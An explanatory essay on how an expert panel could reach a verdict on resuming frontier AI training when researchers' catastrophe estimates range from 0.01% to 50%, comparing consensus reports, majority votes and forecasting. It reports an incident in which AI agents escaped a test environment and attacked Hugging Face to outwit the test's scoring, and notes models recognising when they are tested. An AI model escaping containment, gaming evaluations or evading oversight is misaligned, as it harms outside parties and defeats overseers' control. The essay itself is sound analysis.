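# How an expert panel can reach a verdict when AI researchers disagree about catastrophic risk

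## What the panel is asked and how far apart the experts are

Governments often ask expert panels to answer high-stakes technical questions, such as whether a medicine may go on sale or a nuclear reactor may restart. Those panels can draw on trials, tests and accident records, but a panel on advanced artificial intelligence would have much less evidence. Suppose a government has halted the training of frontier AI models, meaning those that match or exceed the most capable existing systems, and the developers want to resume. The panel must give a yes-or-no answer on whether resuming is safe enough. One member may put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand, while an equally qualified member puts it at one in two.

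Catastrophic risk here means the probability of harm on the scale of a million deaths or worse. Researchers set the threshold differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples, while Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, set it at roughly a tenth of the world's population. The narrower term "existential catastrophe" means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The best-known published estimates mostly concern existential catastrophe, which matters when a panel uses them.

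### Evidence, probability, verdict

The panel has to describe the evidence, estimate a probability and give a verdict. Public argument about AI tends to run the three together.

Describing the evidence is the easiest part to agree on. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech site SMARTmania, reports their finding that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it. An optimist and a pessimist could both accept that account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research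 synthesis chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the evidence in this way for the whole field.

The members disagree when they estimate a probability. One looks at the July incident and sees a badly sealed test environment, which engineers know how to repair. Another sees hundreds of agents cooperating on something nobody had asked for, and expects worse from a stronger model. Agreeing on a statement about the risk does little to settle its probability. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both.

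To reach a verdict, the panel also needs a threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which it must answer "not safe enough". Two members who both estimate the risk at 1% will vote in opposite ways if one would tolerate 2% and the other only 0.1%. Setting the threshold is partly a matter of values, since it means weighing the losses from a longer halt against those from a catastrophe, and knowing more about neural networks does not settle it. There is a good case for setting it before anyone states an estimate, because a panel that sets it afterwards can choose one that gives the answer most members already wanted.

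The panel may also fail to answer, in which case a default determines whether training can restart. Training stays stopped if the halt lasts until the panel lifts it, but can restart if the halt expires on a fixed date. The members are so far apart that whoever drafts the default may end up deciding the case.

### What researchers answer when someone asks for a number

The largest set of estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has surveyed researchers who publish in the leading AI journals and conferences. Its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported the risk figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Asked for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and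 severe disempowerment of humanity, respondents gave a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. Across all three wordings of the question used in the survey, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

In the 2023 round, a year earlier, 1,321 researchers gave lower estimates on the same general question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports these figures with the exact wording of the question. A version limited to the next 100 years, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), also had a median of 5%, with a mean of 14.4%. That question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, though people sometimes quote the 14.4% as the chance of extinction alone. Between the two rounds, the median for the general question doubled while the mean rose by about two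 points. Part of the jump in the median may come from people's preference for round numbers. They answer 5% or 10% far more readily than 7%, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

The survey behind these figures had a response rate of 10%. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The survey team thinks it probably under-sampled researchers at the frontier companies, who publish less than they used to. It also cautions that even experts may be inaccurate about an unprecedented event.

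The wording of a question also affects the answers considerably. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Wording affected forecasts of timing as well. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098.

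Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction in this way inflates the answers. AI Impacts replies in its methodology *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate how robust the method is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which could instead lower the estimates of risk.

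Who answers matters as much as what they are asked. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience, who had chosen to come, gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the 2023 survey. In Field's sample, safety researchers (only about ten people) averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while people in industry averaged 3.57. Whoever appoints a panel therefore partly determines how far apart its answers are, even if unintentionally.

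Some individual researchers give higher estimates than the averages. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half in one of a series of video interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research recorded with current and former staff of the big laboratories. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, a number he finds absurdly high. Palisade admits that its sample is not representative, since it recruited through its own contacts and safety staff are over-represented. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems act on human values), wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Field reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts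 the chance of existential catastrophe at 99%.

Field places Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, at the other extreme and paraphrases his view as a probability of effectively zero. Sceptics' own figures are harder to find than their arguments. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) questions one step in the argument for catastrophe. He grants that some programs can already propose and test improvements to themselves, but says such results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. A panel member who thinks that step is weak could reach a very low probability without disputing any of the evidence about current systems.

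None of these figures can serve as the panel's estimate. Nearly all of them cover AI development as a whole, over a decade, a century or no stated period, while the panel must judge one step. A member who puts the total risk at 10% might put the risk from resuming this training at 0.5%, because she thinks most of the danger lies with later models, or with developers in countries where the halt does not apply. The panel would also count harm that kills a million people and leaves civilisation standing, which would not count in the AI Impacts question. The surveys do show that qualified people disagree enormously.

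The experts' estimates don't determine the panel's verdict either. AI Impacts also asked the researchers whose median estimate was 10% in 2024 which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

### Why the low end of the scale matters most

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 0.1% and 10% are two orders of magnitude apart, while 40% and 50% are about a tenth of one apart. In percentage points the two gaps are nearly equal, at 9.9 and 10, and so are their effects on expected deaths (the probability times the number killed). If a catastrophe would kill a million people, raising its probability from 0.1% to 10% adds 99,000 expected deaths, and raising it from 40% to 50% adds 100,000.

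A disagreement between two members affects the verdict only if the threshold for refusing permission falls between their estimates. Members who put the chance of a million deaths at 40% and 50% would probably both refuse, since it is hard to picture a government that would accept a 40% chance but not a 50% chance. The panel can ignore their disagreement. Any threshold that someone might seriously propose is likely to be a few percent or lower, and at a few percent, a member who believes 0.1% would grant permission while a member who believes 10% would refuse it.

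Low estimates are also harder to reconcile by argument. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, new evidence multiplies the odds of catastrophe by how much more likely that evidence is if catastrophe is coming than if it is not. A probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so moving a member from 0.1% to 10% takes evidence that is 111 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Moving a member from 40% to 50% takes a factor of 1.5, which one decent experiment might provide.

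### Why nobody has a track record on this question

Forecasters can be compared by their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, over a hundred days given a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about seventy. Calibration can't be used to choose between experts on AI catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened, and if one caused human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

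A safe outcome would be only weak evidence about which expert is right. Suppose training resumes and nothing goes wrong. The member who put the risk at 0.1% had given that outcome a probability of 99.9%, and the member who said 10% had given it 90%, so the result favours the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.11. If every resumption carried the same independent risk, the panel would have to permit about 22 of them, all ending well, before the record favoured the lower estimate by ten to one. A government can't responsibly run that test, because if the 10% estimate were right, the chance of getting through all 22 unharmed would be only about one in ten.

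Experts can build a track record on questions that will be settled sooner. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters about AI, asked its panel whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%. By 2040 one group's forecasts will look better than the other's. It is unclear whether good judgement about mathematics carries over to judgement about catastrophe, and a panel that must answer this year cannot wait to find out. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped found modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, and added, "Nobody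 knows how to estimate it," according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case* in International Business Times Australia.

### Four methods and a nine-member panel

Panels and researchers have four main ways of dealing with such a spread.

A consensus report is a text that all or nearly all members accept. When members disagree about a sentence, they redraft it, looking for wording that both sides can accept, rather than vote on it.

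In a majority vote with published dissents, the members vote on the question and the majority's answer becomes the panel's decision. The outvoted members sign a statement of their reasons, which the panel publishes with the decision.

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting probabilities from experts and, usually, combining them into one. In its best-known form, the Delphi method, experts answer in rounds. Between rounds, they see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own.

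In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together and agree in advance on questions or tests that could change their minds. They look for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the disputed risk.

An invented panel makes the methods easier to compare. Its nine members must say whether a halted training run may resume. Each has privately estimated the probability that resuming it will lead, within ten years, to harm on the scale of a million deaths or worse. The government has set the threshold for this probability at 2%, after comparing the losses from a longer halt with those from a catastrophe.

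| Member | Estimate | As a chance | Answer at a 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | Safe enough |
| B | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | Safe enough |
| C | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | Safe enough |
| D | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | Safe enough |
| E | 1% | 1 in 100 | Safe enough |
| F | 5% | 1 in 20 | Not safe enough |
| G | 10% | 1 in 10 | Not safe enough |
| H | 20% | 1 in 5 | Not safe enough |
| I | 50% | 1 in 2 | Not safe enough |

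The highest estimate is 5,000 times the lowest. Five members fall below the threshold and four above it, so the result could change if one member switched sides. Only E and F are close to switching. E would have to double her estimate to reach the threshold, and F would have to cut his by a little more than half. A and B would have to raise theirs two-hundredfold, and member I would have to lower theirs by a factor of 25. This report applies each of the four methods in turn to the same nine members, with the same estimates and the same 2% threshold.

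## Consensus reports

Suppose the nine members are writing a consensus report, and the first draft opens with "The risk from resuming is low." Members A to D accept it, E hesitates, and F to I object. The drafter tries "The risk is probably low," but F to I still object. The drafter then tries "The risk may be low, but the evidence is poor," and A and B object because they think the evidence is good enough. After a few more attempts, the sentence reads "There is substantial uncertainty about the risk," and the objections stop, although nobody has changed their estimate of the risk.

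This is the procedure at its worst. Redrafting also forces members to read one another's evidence, and it catches errors and overstatement. Where data are plentiful, it can bring people to the same view. Climate science is the usual example, and people who want a consensus on AI risk tend to have it in mind.

### From first draft to approval

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has countries as its members, but scientists write its reports. The procedures of the IPCC (2013) set out the following steps:

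1. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. Elected officers of the IPCC choose authors from the lists, aiming for a range of scientific views.
2. The authors write a first draft, mainly from peer-reviewed research.
3. Outside experts comment on it, normally for eight weeks.
4. The authors revise, and governments and experts comment on the second draft for at least eight weeks.
5. The authors prepare the final draft, and governments comment on its summary for at least eight weeks more.
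6. Governments meet to endorse the report.

Governments can endorse a text in two ways. They "accept" the long chapters, which means they consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not debated each line. They "approve" the short summary for policymakers line by line, and a sentence that some of them firmly oppose goes back for rewording.

The rules also cover disagreement that remains after redrafting. The IPCC (2024) requires lead authors to record views that "cannot be reconciled with a consensus view" but are still scientifically or technically valid. Under the IPCC's governing principles (reprinted by the US Environmental Protection Agency, 2016), governments must use their best endeavours to reach consensus at their own meetings. If they cannot agree on a report, they must explain the differing views and, on request, record them.

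An IPCC report may include dissenting views, but only those that the authors who hold the consensus view judge valid. Outsiders can check these judgments, at least roughly, because the IPCC publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies after it accepts a report. A panel on AI could publish the same records with little extra work.

The IPCC also ties its likelihood terms to numbers so that vague words don't hide disagreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues (2010) set out the scale in a *Guidance Note* for lead authors. In the upper half, "virtually certain" means at least 99% and "likely" means at least 66%. A panel on catastrophic risk would need the lower half, shown here with the panel members whose estimates fall under each term.

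| IPCC term | Probability | Members it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | A to E |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | A to F |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | A to G |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | A to H |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | I |

Eight of the nine could sign the statement that a catastrophe is "unlikely", although their estimates run from 0.01% to 20%. The lowest term covers estimates up to 1%, so the scale cannot separate A from E, whose estimates differ by a factor of 100. The scale also has no boundary at the panel's 2% threshold. It suits questions such as whether heatwaves will become more frequent, where the answer usually lies in the middle of the scale. The guidance does allow authors to give a numerical range instead of a term, and a panel on AI would need to give one.

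The same guidance warns authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. It suggests that each author write down their own assessment before the discussion starts. The nine members have already done this privately. If they throw those notes away once drafting begins, nobody will be able to tell whether members who later agree were persuaded or just tired.

### Who holds the pen

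Whoever approves the final wording of a consensus report decides how much disagreement it shows. At the IPCC, governments have the final say on the summary, which is the part most politicians read. According to an IPCC factsheet (2018), scientists may afterwards change the accepted chapters only to make them consistent with the summary, correct grammar or make minor edits. *Governmental Approval*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, describes a long argument over how this affects the science. John Houghton, who helped lead the IPCC, maintained that no wording had been added or changed for political reasons, but social scientists have increasingly disputed that.

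The International AI Safety Report gives one person the final decision. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures for the first edition. Countries that had attended the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park nominated an advisory panel, and the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, was to seek consensus among its members. If they could not agree, he would decide, including on the wording of the final version. Members who still disagreed could ask for a footnote or an appendix entry.

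By the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the nominees' role as "technical feedback only". The independent writing team, led by the Chair, had full discretion over the content. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it, so none of the more than 100 contributing experts has to agree with every sentence. It is a consensus report only in a loose sense, since the writers could overrule objections without redrafting to resolve them. This meant they could finish on time and no government could strike out a line.

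The members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI write its reports themselves. The General Assembly established the panel in 2025, and its 40 members serve in a personal capacity under two co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out that July. According to the disclaimer, there is "a broad consensus among its members", but no member need endorse every point. Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". Before the panel began work, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed a two-thirds vote for cases where consensus failed.

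A disclaimer of this kind makes a report much easier to finish, because a member who dislikes one paragraph can still sign the whole document. But readers can't tell whether one member or fifteen rejected the passage on losing control of AI systems, or whether those who did found it alarmist or complacent.

None of the three bodies gives verdicts. The IPCC's summaries must be relevant to policy but neutral about it, the Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, and the UN panel describes itself as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Their founders designed them to describe evidence. A panel that must say whether training may resume would be using the procedure for a job that these bodies deliberately avoid.

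### What the AI reports do with the spread

Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 edition: "Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly." By loss of control, they mean scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They report that some experts consider this implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe.

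The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), divided the experts differently. It listed some who considered loss of control implausible, some who considered it likely, and others who saw a risk of modest likelihood that deserved consideration because of its severity. The 2026 wording combines the last two groups. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both call it likely enough to deserve attention, but the difference between them is most of what a decision-maker would want to know. The older sentence concerned systems that actively undermine human control within the next several years, while the newer one sets no period. Still, the wording could have changed this way without any expert changing their mind.

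Neither sentence gives a probability for any group or the size of each group. Leaving the numbers out is defensible, because the best-known survey figures come from the small minority of researchers who answered, and they shift with the wording of the question. A median of 5% or 10% printed in an official report would soon circulate without those caveats. But without numbers, "varies greatly" is ambiguous. A reader could take it to mean a range from 5% to 15%, which lies entirely above a 2% threshold, or one from 0.01% to 50%, which straddles it.

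The 2026 edition is more useful on why the experts disagree. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions: what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against their overseers, and in what settings people will deploy them. A panel could start by debating these questions. It might find that two researchers agree on the first but disagree on the second.

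The experts also agreed on a good deal about present systems. In the 2025 edition, Bengio reports that they agreed existing systems posed no meaningful risk of active loss of control. The 2026 edition repeats that current systems lack the necessary capabilities, but adds that relevant abilities had improved in testing and that models were getting better at recognising when they were being tested. Such statements go out of date quickly, and the evidence in the 2026 edition stops at December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack did not meet the report's definition of loss of control, because OpenAI regained control, but a panel considering whether to resume training would hardly want to rely on a description written before it happened.

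The 2025 edition had run into the same problem. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, that went well beyond earlier models in programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note in his own name, admitting that many experts, including him, had until recently thought one of the results was out of reach. A committee of nine writers could not have done that so fast. Under IPCC rules, the three rounds of review alone would take at least 22 weeks, even with the shortest permitted expert review of six weeks. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, so it might have doubled before the reviewers finished.

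The United Nations report uses stronger language on catastrophe than one might expect from 40 people from 37 countries. The panel writes that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The report gives no probability, and all nine members of the invented panel could accept "may", including the two who think the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand.

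In its economic chapter, the UN panel handled a wide spread of forecasts differently, noting that they span an order of magnitude and then listing them. Conservative estimates put AI's contribution to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) at under 1% over ten years. In intermediate estimates, gross domestic product is 5% to 7% higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The panel also cited a large survey of forecasts in which the median for the United States was about 1.2% a year by 2030.

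A consensus body can print a wide range of numbers and a median without its members agreeing on a figure, because they only have to agree that other people published those numbers. Economists routinely produce models and forecasts, which gave the panel something to cite, whereas the numbers on AI catastrophe come mostly from surveys and interviews. Those numbers are weaker evidence, but a panel could print them and state their weaknesses, and readers would learn more from that than from being told that a catastrophe "may" happen.

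Agreement between the two AI reports also counts for less than it seems to, because the groups behind them are not independent. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Two of the UN panel's members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and the UN panel cites that report for several of its own claims about risk.

### Does redrafting cut off the worst case?

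Critics say consensus reports leave out extreme outcomes because those are the easiest to object to. Their best-known example is the IPCC's 2007 report, which projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of the century, across several emissions scenarios. The models behind that range included the expansion of warming water and the melting of ice, but not the possibility that the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would slide into the sea faster and faster, as some glaciers had recently begun to do.

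The 2001 report had given 9 to 88 centimetres. The two reports used different end dates and treated uncertainty differently, and the new upper figure left out the process that worried many glaciologists most. Someone who compared only the headline ranges would have wrongly concluded that the worst case had improved by nearly 30 centimetres.

Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that now the IPCC had established the basic science, policymakers needed to hear about the extreme possibilities that a consensus may exclude or play down. They asked the IPCC to give more weight to observations and theory where models were weak, and to report the range of views among its authors. In *Climate Change Prediction*, Brysse and colleagues (2013) compared earlier projections with what had happened and found that scientists had more often underestimated change than exaggerated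 it. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and blamed scientific norms, under which scientists earn respect for restraint and scepticism and risk losing more of it for a dramatic claim than for a dull one.

The 2007 authors have a good defence. They said openly that the range left out rapid changes in ice flow. They estimated that the upper figures would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres if the flow increased in step with temperature, and added that larger values "cannot be excluded". Their job was to assess published research, and nobody had yet published a model that could put a trustworthy number on the ice sheets. Had they made one up, critics would have attacked that instead, with better reason. Nor did the procedure prevent later authors from doing more. In 2021 the IPCC reported that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions,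 and labelled it as an outcome of low likelihood and high impact. (By then, researchers had also asked ice-sheet specialists individually for their probabilities.)

I think most readers of the 2007 summary would agree that the charge is partly true. The summary gave numbers for the milder cases but described the worst case in a sentence without any.

 Engineers who design sea walls work from the numbers.

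For sea level, the danger was that the upper end would be left out. On the nine-member AI panel, redrafting would remove both ends, because members F to I would object to a sentence based on A's estimate as firmly as members A to D would object to one based on I's. "Least drama" predicts that the low estimates would survive better, since "one in ten thousand" sounds more sober than "one in two", but their survival wouldn't show that they are closer to the truth.

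### Consensus as a condition for going ahead

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They want the ban to stay until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably".

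The statement does not specify what share of experts would make a consensus broad, which experts count, or how small a risk they must agree on for "safely" to apply. The risk threshold matters most, because anyone who wanted to announce a broad consensus could get one by setting the threshold high enough. On the nine-member panel, four members (44%) believe the risk from resuming is no higher than 0.1%, five (56%) no higher than 2%, seven (78%) no higher than 10%, and eight (89%) no higher than 25%.

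The AI Impacts survey, which asked about AI in general, shows the same effect on a larger scale. Only 49% of respondents put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad below 10%, but 74% put it below 25%. Agreement among three-quarters of respondents might pass for a broad consensus, but few people would consider AI safe merely because the risk was below 25%.

Supporters of the statement can answer that it is a public appeal, not a statute, and that regulators could fill in the figures later. They can also defend the demanding test itself. If a mistake could be irreversible, it seems reasonable to make the developers persuade the doubters first. But a strict reading gives the most pessimistic expert a veto. Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, and member I might never be persuaded. The wording therefore functions much like a default, because the ban continues for as long as the experts disagree.

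AI researchers have reached consensus on other matters. In 2025 more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore and produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They agreed to prioritize research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems after deployment. People with very different estimates of catastrophic risk can all sign such a list, because better tests are worth having whether the risk is 0.1% or 50%. Their signatures are therefore little evidence of how large they think the risk is.

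*NeurIPS Should Lead Scientific Consensus on AI Policy* (2025) proposes a more permanent arrangement. It argues that many institutions produce evidence and a few now synthesise it, but none is responsible for forming a consensus. It considers NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, the best candidate for that job, and rejects the objection that AI researchers disagree too much. Its position is convincing for narrow questions, such as whether a test measures what its designers claim. It is less convincing for the probability of catastrophe, because AI Impacts surveys the same research community, and discussing the question at a conference would not by itself narrow the range of answers.

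### What all nine members could sign

With enough patience, the nine members could agree on quite a substantial report. It might include these sentences:

- In July 2026, AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked an outside company.
- Existing tests cannot rule out that a more capable model would do something similar.
- A catastrophe that kills a million people or more is possible if training resumes.
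- Members' estimates of its probability range from 0.01% to 50%.
- The members disagree mainly about whether future models would act against their overseers, and whether the developers would notice in time.
- Developers should report serious incidents to the government within days.

A minister would learn a lot from this, especially from the fourth sentence, which is more informative than anything in the two international reports on the same point. But none of the six sentences answers the question. More drafting would not help, because any sentence about the risk that both A and I can sincerely sign while keeping their estimates must be compatible with a risk of 0.01% and with a risk of 50%. The first figure is below the 2% threshold and the second is above it, so the sentence is compatible with both "safe enough" and "not safe enough".

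Since rewording the verdict isn't enough, the members can agree only if some of them change their estimates or sign a verdict they disagree with. If they change their estimates, a unanimous "safe enough" would require all four members above the threshold to move below it, and a unanimous refusal would require all five below it to move above it. If some members instead signed for the sake of unity or because they were tired, the minister would receive a unanimous answer that conceals a five-to-four split.

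A more promising route is to change the proposal. The developers might accept stricter isolation, outside monitors with the power to stop the run, and a limit on computing power. If every member believed that these conditions would cut the risk by a factor of five, F's estimate would fall from 5% to 1% and G's from 10% to 2%, so seven of the nine could answer "safe enough". H's estimate would still be 4% and member I's 10%. To reach the threshold, member I would have to believe that the conditions cut the risk by a factor of 25, which is unlikely for someone who expects a capable model to outwit its monitors.

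Negotiating over conditions is still useful, because it can reduce the danger as well as the disagreement. The panel needs authority to attach conditions, and it has to spell them out. All nine members would probably agree quickly to "Training may resume with appropriate safeguards," but they would interpret it differently. Member A would take "appropriate" to mean the safeguards already in place, and member I safeguards that don't exist yet.

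## Majority votes with published dissents

A vote can give the minister the yes-or-no answer that redrafting could not. On the nine-member panel, members A to E give estimates below the 2% threshold and F to I give estimates above it, so the panel votes five to four to resume training. Nobody has to sign a sentence they don't believe, and the four outvoted members publish a dissent explaining where they think the majority went wrong.

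Many appeal courts decide by majority vote and publish dissents. With an odd number of members and no abstentions, a vote always produces an answer. But the count gives the minister much less information about the risk than it seems to.

### The fifth estimate decides the vote

A majority vote on whether the risk is below 2% tests whether the median estimate is below 2%. The median of the nine estimates is E's 1%, with four estimates below it and four above. When the median is under the threshold, at least five members are under it and the panel votes "safe enough"; when the median is over, at least five are over and the panel refuses.

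The other eight estimates affect the vote only by being above or below 2%. If Member I's estimate fell from 50% to 6%, the vote would still be five to four. The same is true if A's and B's estimates rose a hundredfold, to 1%. But if E alone moved from 1% to 3%, training would stay halted. A minister who hears only "five to four" can't tell whether the most worried member puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% or 6%.

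This bluntness has an advantage. Member I gains no influence by claiming 90%, and A gains none by claiming one in a billion, so members have little reason to exaggerate. (If the panel took the mean instead, one high estimate could settle the outcome.)

The vote also tracks the median only if everyone uses the same threshold. Suppose E privately thinks a 1% chance of a million deaths is intolerable and votes against resuming. The panel now refuses by five to four, although nobody's estimate has changed. The minister would take this for a judgement about AI, when the result came from E's values. Members could instead write their estimates on the ballot and let the secretary compare them with 2%, which would also record the spread.

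### Requiring two-thirds

Many bodies require more than a simple majority when the stakes are high. If six of the nine must agree before training resumes, the sixth-lowest estimate, F's 5%, has to be below the threshold.

| Votes needed to resume | Estimate that must be below 2% | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 (simple majority) | E's 1% | Training resumes |
| 6 of 9 (two-thirds) | F's 5% | Training stays halted |
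| 7 of 9 (three-quarters) | G's 10% | Training stays halted |
| 9 of 9 (unanimity) | Member I's 50% | Training stays halted |

The same two-thirds rule can favour the developers. If the panel needed six votes to keep the halt, the four members opposed to resuming training would fall short and training would resume. If either answer needed six votes to pass, the panel would reach no verdict and the default would apply. Whoever writes the rule has to specify which side must reach two-thirds.

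The usual argument for a supermajority is that wrongly allowing work to resume may have irreversible consequences, while wrongly refusing mostly wastes time and money. But the government already weighed those losses when it chose 2%, so requiring extra votes arguably counts the same caution twice. Defenders can reply that the threshold sets how much risk to accept if the estimates are right, and the extra votes protect against a median that is too low. That worry is fair, but the government could address it more openly by lowering the threshold. At 0.5%, E would vote against resuming and a simple majority would refuse.

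The Oxford proposal for the UN's scientific panel on AI used two-thirds votes mainly to stop governments from holding up a report. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a council of 40 member states above a committee of 15 to 20 independent experts. The experts would agree on the annual report by consensus and include all credible positions. The council could change the wording only if two-thirds of its members (at least 27 states) approved each amendment. Any state could add a dissenting footnote. The council would try to approve the whole report by consensus and, if that failed, would need a two-thirds vote.

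Under these rules, a few governments could not strike out a sentence they disliked, which is an improvement on line-by-line approval. However, only states can record their dissent in footnotes. An expert who disagreed with the rest of the committee would still depend on colleagues to accept her view as credible. Morse and colleagues give the experts a two-thirds vote, but only for approving the reports of specialist working groups. The UN panel that began work in 2026 relies instead on broad agreement and a disclaimer.

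### How often a majority is right

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for trusting majorities. Suppose nine people vote on a question with one right answer. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their votes are independent, meaning that whether one voter is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. The chance that at least five are right, and so that the majority is right, is about 73%. With 101 such voters, it would be about 98%. In general, if each voter is independent and more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. This result is called the Condorcet jury theorem.

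The 73% is an average over every way the vote might go, and a close vote deserves less trust. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, each vote for "safe enough" multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each vote against divides them by 1.5. In a five-to-four split, eight votes cancel out, leaving odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance, that the majority is right. The minister has learned as much as she would have from asking one member. A unanimous vote would have given her 97% confidence in the answer.

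By the same arithmetic, requiring a supermajority of six votes for either answer lowers the chance of a wrong verdict from 27% to 10%, but the panel then reaches no verdict 42% of the time.

AI researchers are not independent in Condorcet's sense. They read the same papers, many trained in the same few laboratories, and on this panel they would all see the same test results. If the nine members came from three research groups, and each group always voted together, the panel would in effect have three voters, and its majority would be right 65% of the time. If all nine followed one test, the majority would be right 60% of the time. Adding members doesn't correct errors they all share. If the published evidence misleads nearly everyone one time in five, a panel of a thousand will still be wrong about one time in five.

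No one knows whether AI experts are right more often than not about catastrophe. If nine members voted independently and each had only a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be right 27% of the time, and the minister would do better to ask one member at random. Being right is also hard to define, because a safe outcome is almost as likely if the risk is 5% as if it is 1%. The best available definition of the right answer is the one a careful person would reach with all the evidence, but nobody can check the panel's verdict against that afterwards.

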